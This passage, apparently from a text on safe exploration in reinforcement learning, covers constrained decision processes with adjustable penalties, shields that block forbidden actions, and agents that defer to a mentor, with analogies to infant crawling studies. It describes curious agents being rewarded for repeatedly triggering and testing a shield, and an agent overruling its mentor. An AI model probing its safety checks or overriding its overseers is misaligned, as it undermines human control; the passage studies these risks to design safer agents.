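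A version that phased in this correction during training scored significantly higher than ordinary random network distillation (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). Phasing it in makes sense because the agent's estimates are poor at the start. The method works even if episodes never end, and it allows the curiosity reward to depend on future actions. But the proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve.

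All these guarantees cover only the policy that the agent has at the end of successful training. A household robot could still break many glasses during training. The guarantees also treat the task reward as the standard of good behaviour. If the designer forgot to penalise opening other people's packages, a method that preserves the best policy for the task will not add that penalty.

### Explicit safety constraints

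A designer can specify what the agent must not do separately from its reward. The standard formulation is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has both a reward and a number called a cost. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot hits a person and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

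Many training methods turn the limit into an adjustable penalty:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic − λ × cost

The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. Training sets the size of the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large it must be to outweigh curiosity.

The drawback is that the agent has to cause harm before the penalty becomes large enough. Suppose an agent, like the one in Montezuma's Revenge, keeps jumping over a skull. Each jump earns 0.2 in weighted curiosity reward and has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent, and each death counts as 1 unit of harm. The penalty outweighs the reward only when λ exceeds 2. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each death, the agent will die about 20 times, over roughly 200 jumps, before it has a reason to stop. Learning this way is acceptable in a video game but not for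 a robot among people. A limit on expected harm also permits occasional disasters if they are rare enough.

A stricter approach uses a shield, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. If the shield is correct, the agent never has to experience the harm. But the designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous in which situations, and a cautious rule also blocks many safe actions.

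The infants' limits at the adjustable drop illustrate how much a single barrier for all of them would restrict the abler ones. The least able crawler could manage 6 centimetres, the average crawler 12 and the most able 22. A barrier that stopped every crawler at drops above 6 centimetres would remove half of the average crawler's range and almost three quarters of the most able crawler's. Karasik and colleagues could set a separate limit for each infant, but finding it took an average of 44 trials, with an experimenter there to catch the infant after each mistake. A designer who wants a less restrictive shield likewise needs either good prior knowledge of the agent's abilities or a safe way to test them.

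A shield can also become a source of curiosity reward. Infants tested repeatedly on slopes grew more cautious over time, even though someone always caught them. A curious agent may have no such aversion to falling. If the agent can't easily predict when the shield will intervene, a prediction-error reward would keep rewarding it for triggering the shield. An information-gain reward should fade once the agent has learned how the shield works, but the agent would still have an incentive to test it first.

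### Asking a mentor

Designers who cannot list the dangers may still know someone who can avoid them. Cohen and colleagues used this idea in Mentee, the agent that left exploration to a mentor in their grid of traps. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and otherwise acts on what it has already learned. It outperformed the mentor there, but the mentor was weak, and the formal guarantee is only that Mentee will eventually perform at least about as well as its mentor.

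Mentee gives up some exploration in return for safety. If the mentor never opens a certain door, Mentee may never find out what is behind it. The designer also needs a mentor who can act safely in every situation where Mentee may ask for help, and who is available for as long as Mentee keeps asking.

How often an agent asks its mentor depends on how it measures its uncertainty. Suppose it asks whenever the next observation is likely to carry more than 0.01 bits. If it watches a fair coin being tossed and uses surprisal, it will ask at every toss, forever, but if it uses the expected information gain between successive forecasts, it will stop after about half a dozen tosses. A reward that fails the noise test is therefore also a poor rule for deciding when to ask, since it would waste the mentor's time on questions nobody can answer.

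Mentors also make mistakes. The mothers at the adjustable drop, on the researchers' instructions, encouraged their infants to cross drops far too large for them. The experienced infants were safer because they ignored this advice, whereas an agent that always deferred would have fallen. But an agent should overrule its mentor only if it can judge its own abilities accurately, which the new walkers could not do. Neural networks' estimates of uncertainty are similarly unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so an agent may fail to ask for help when it most needs it.
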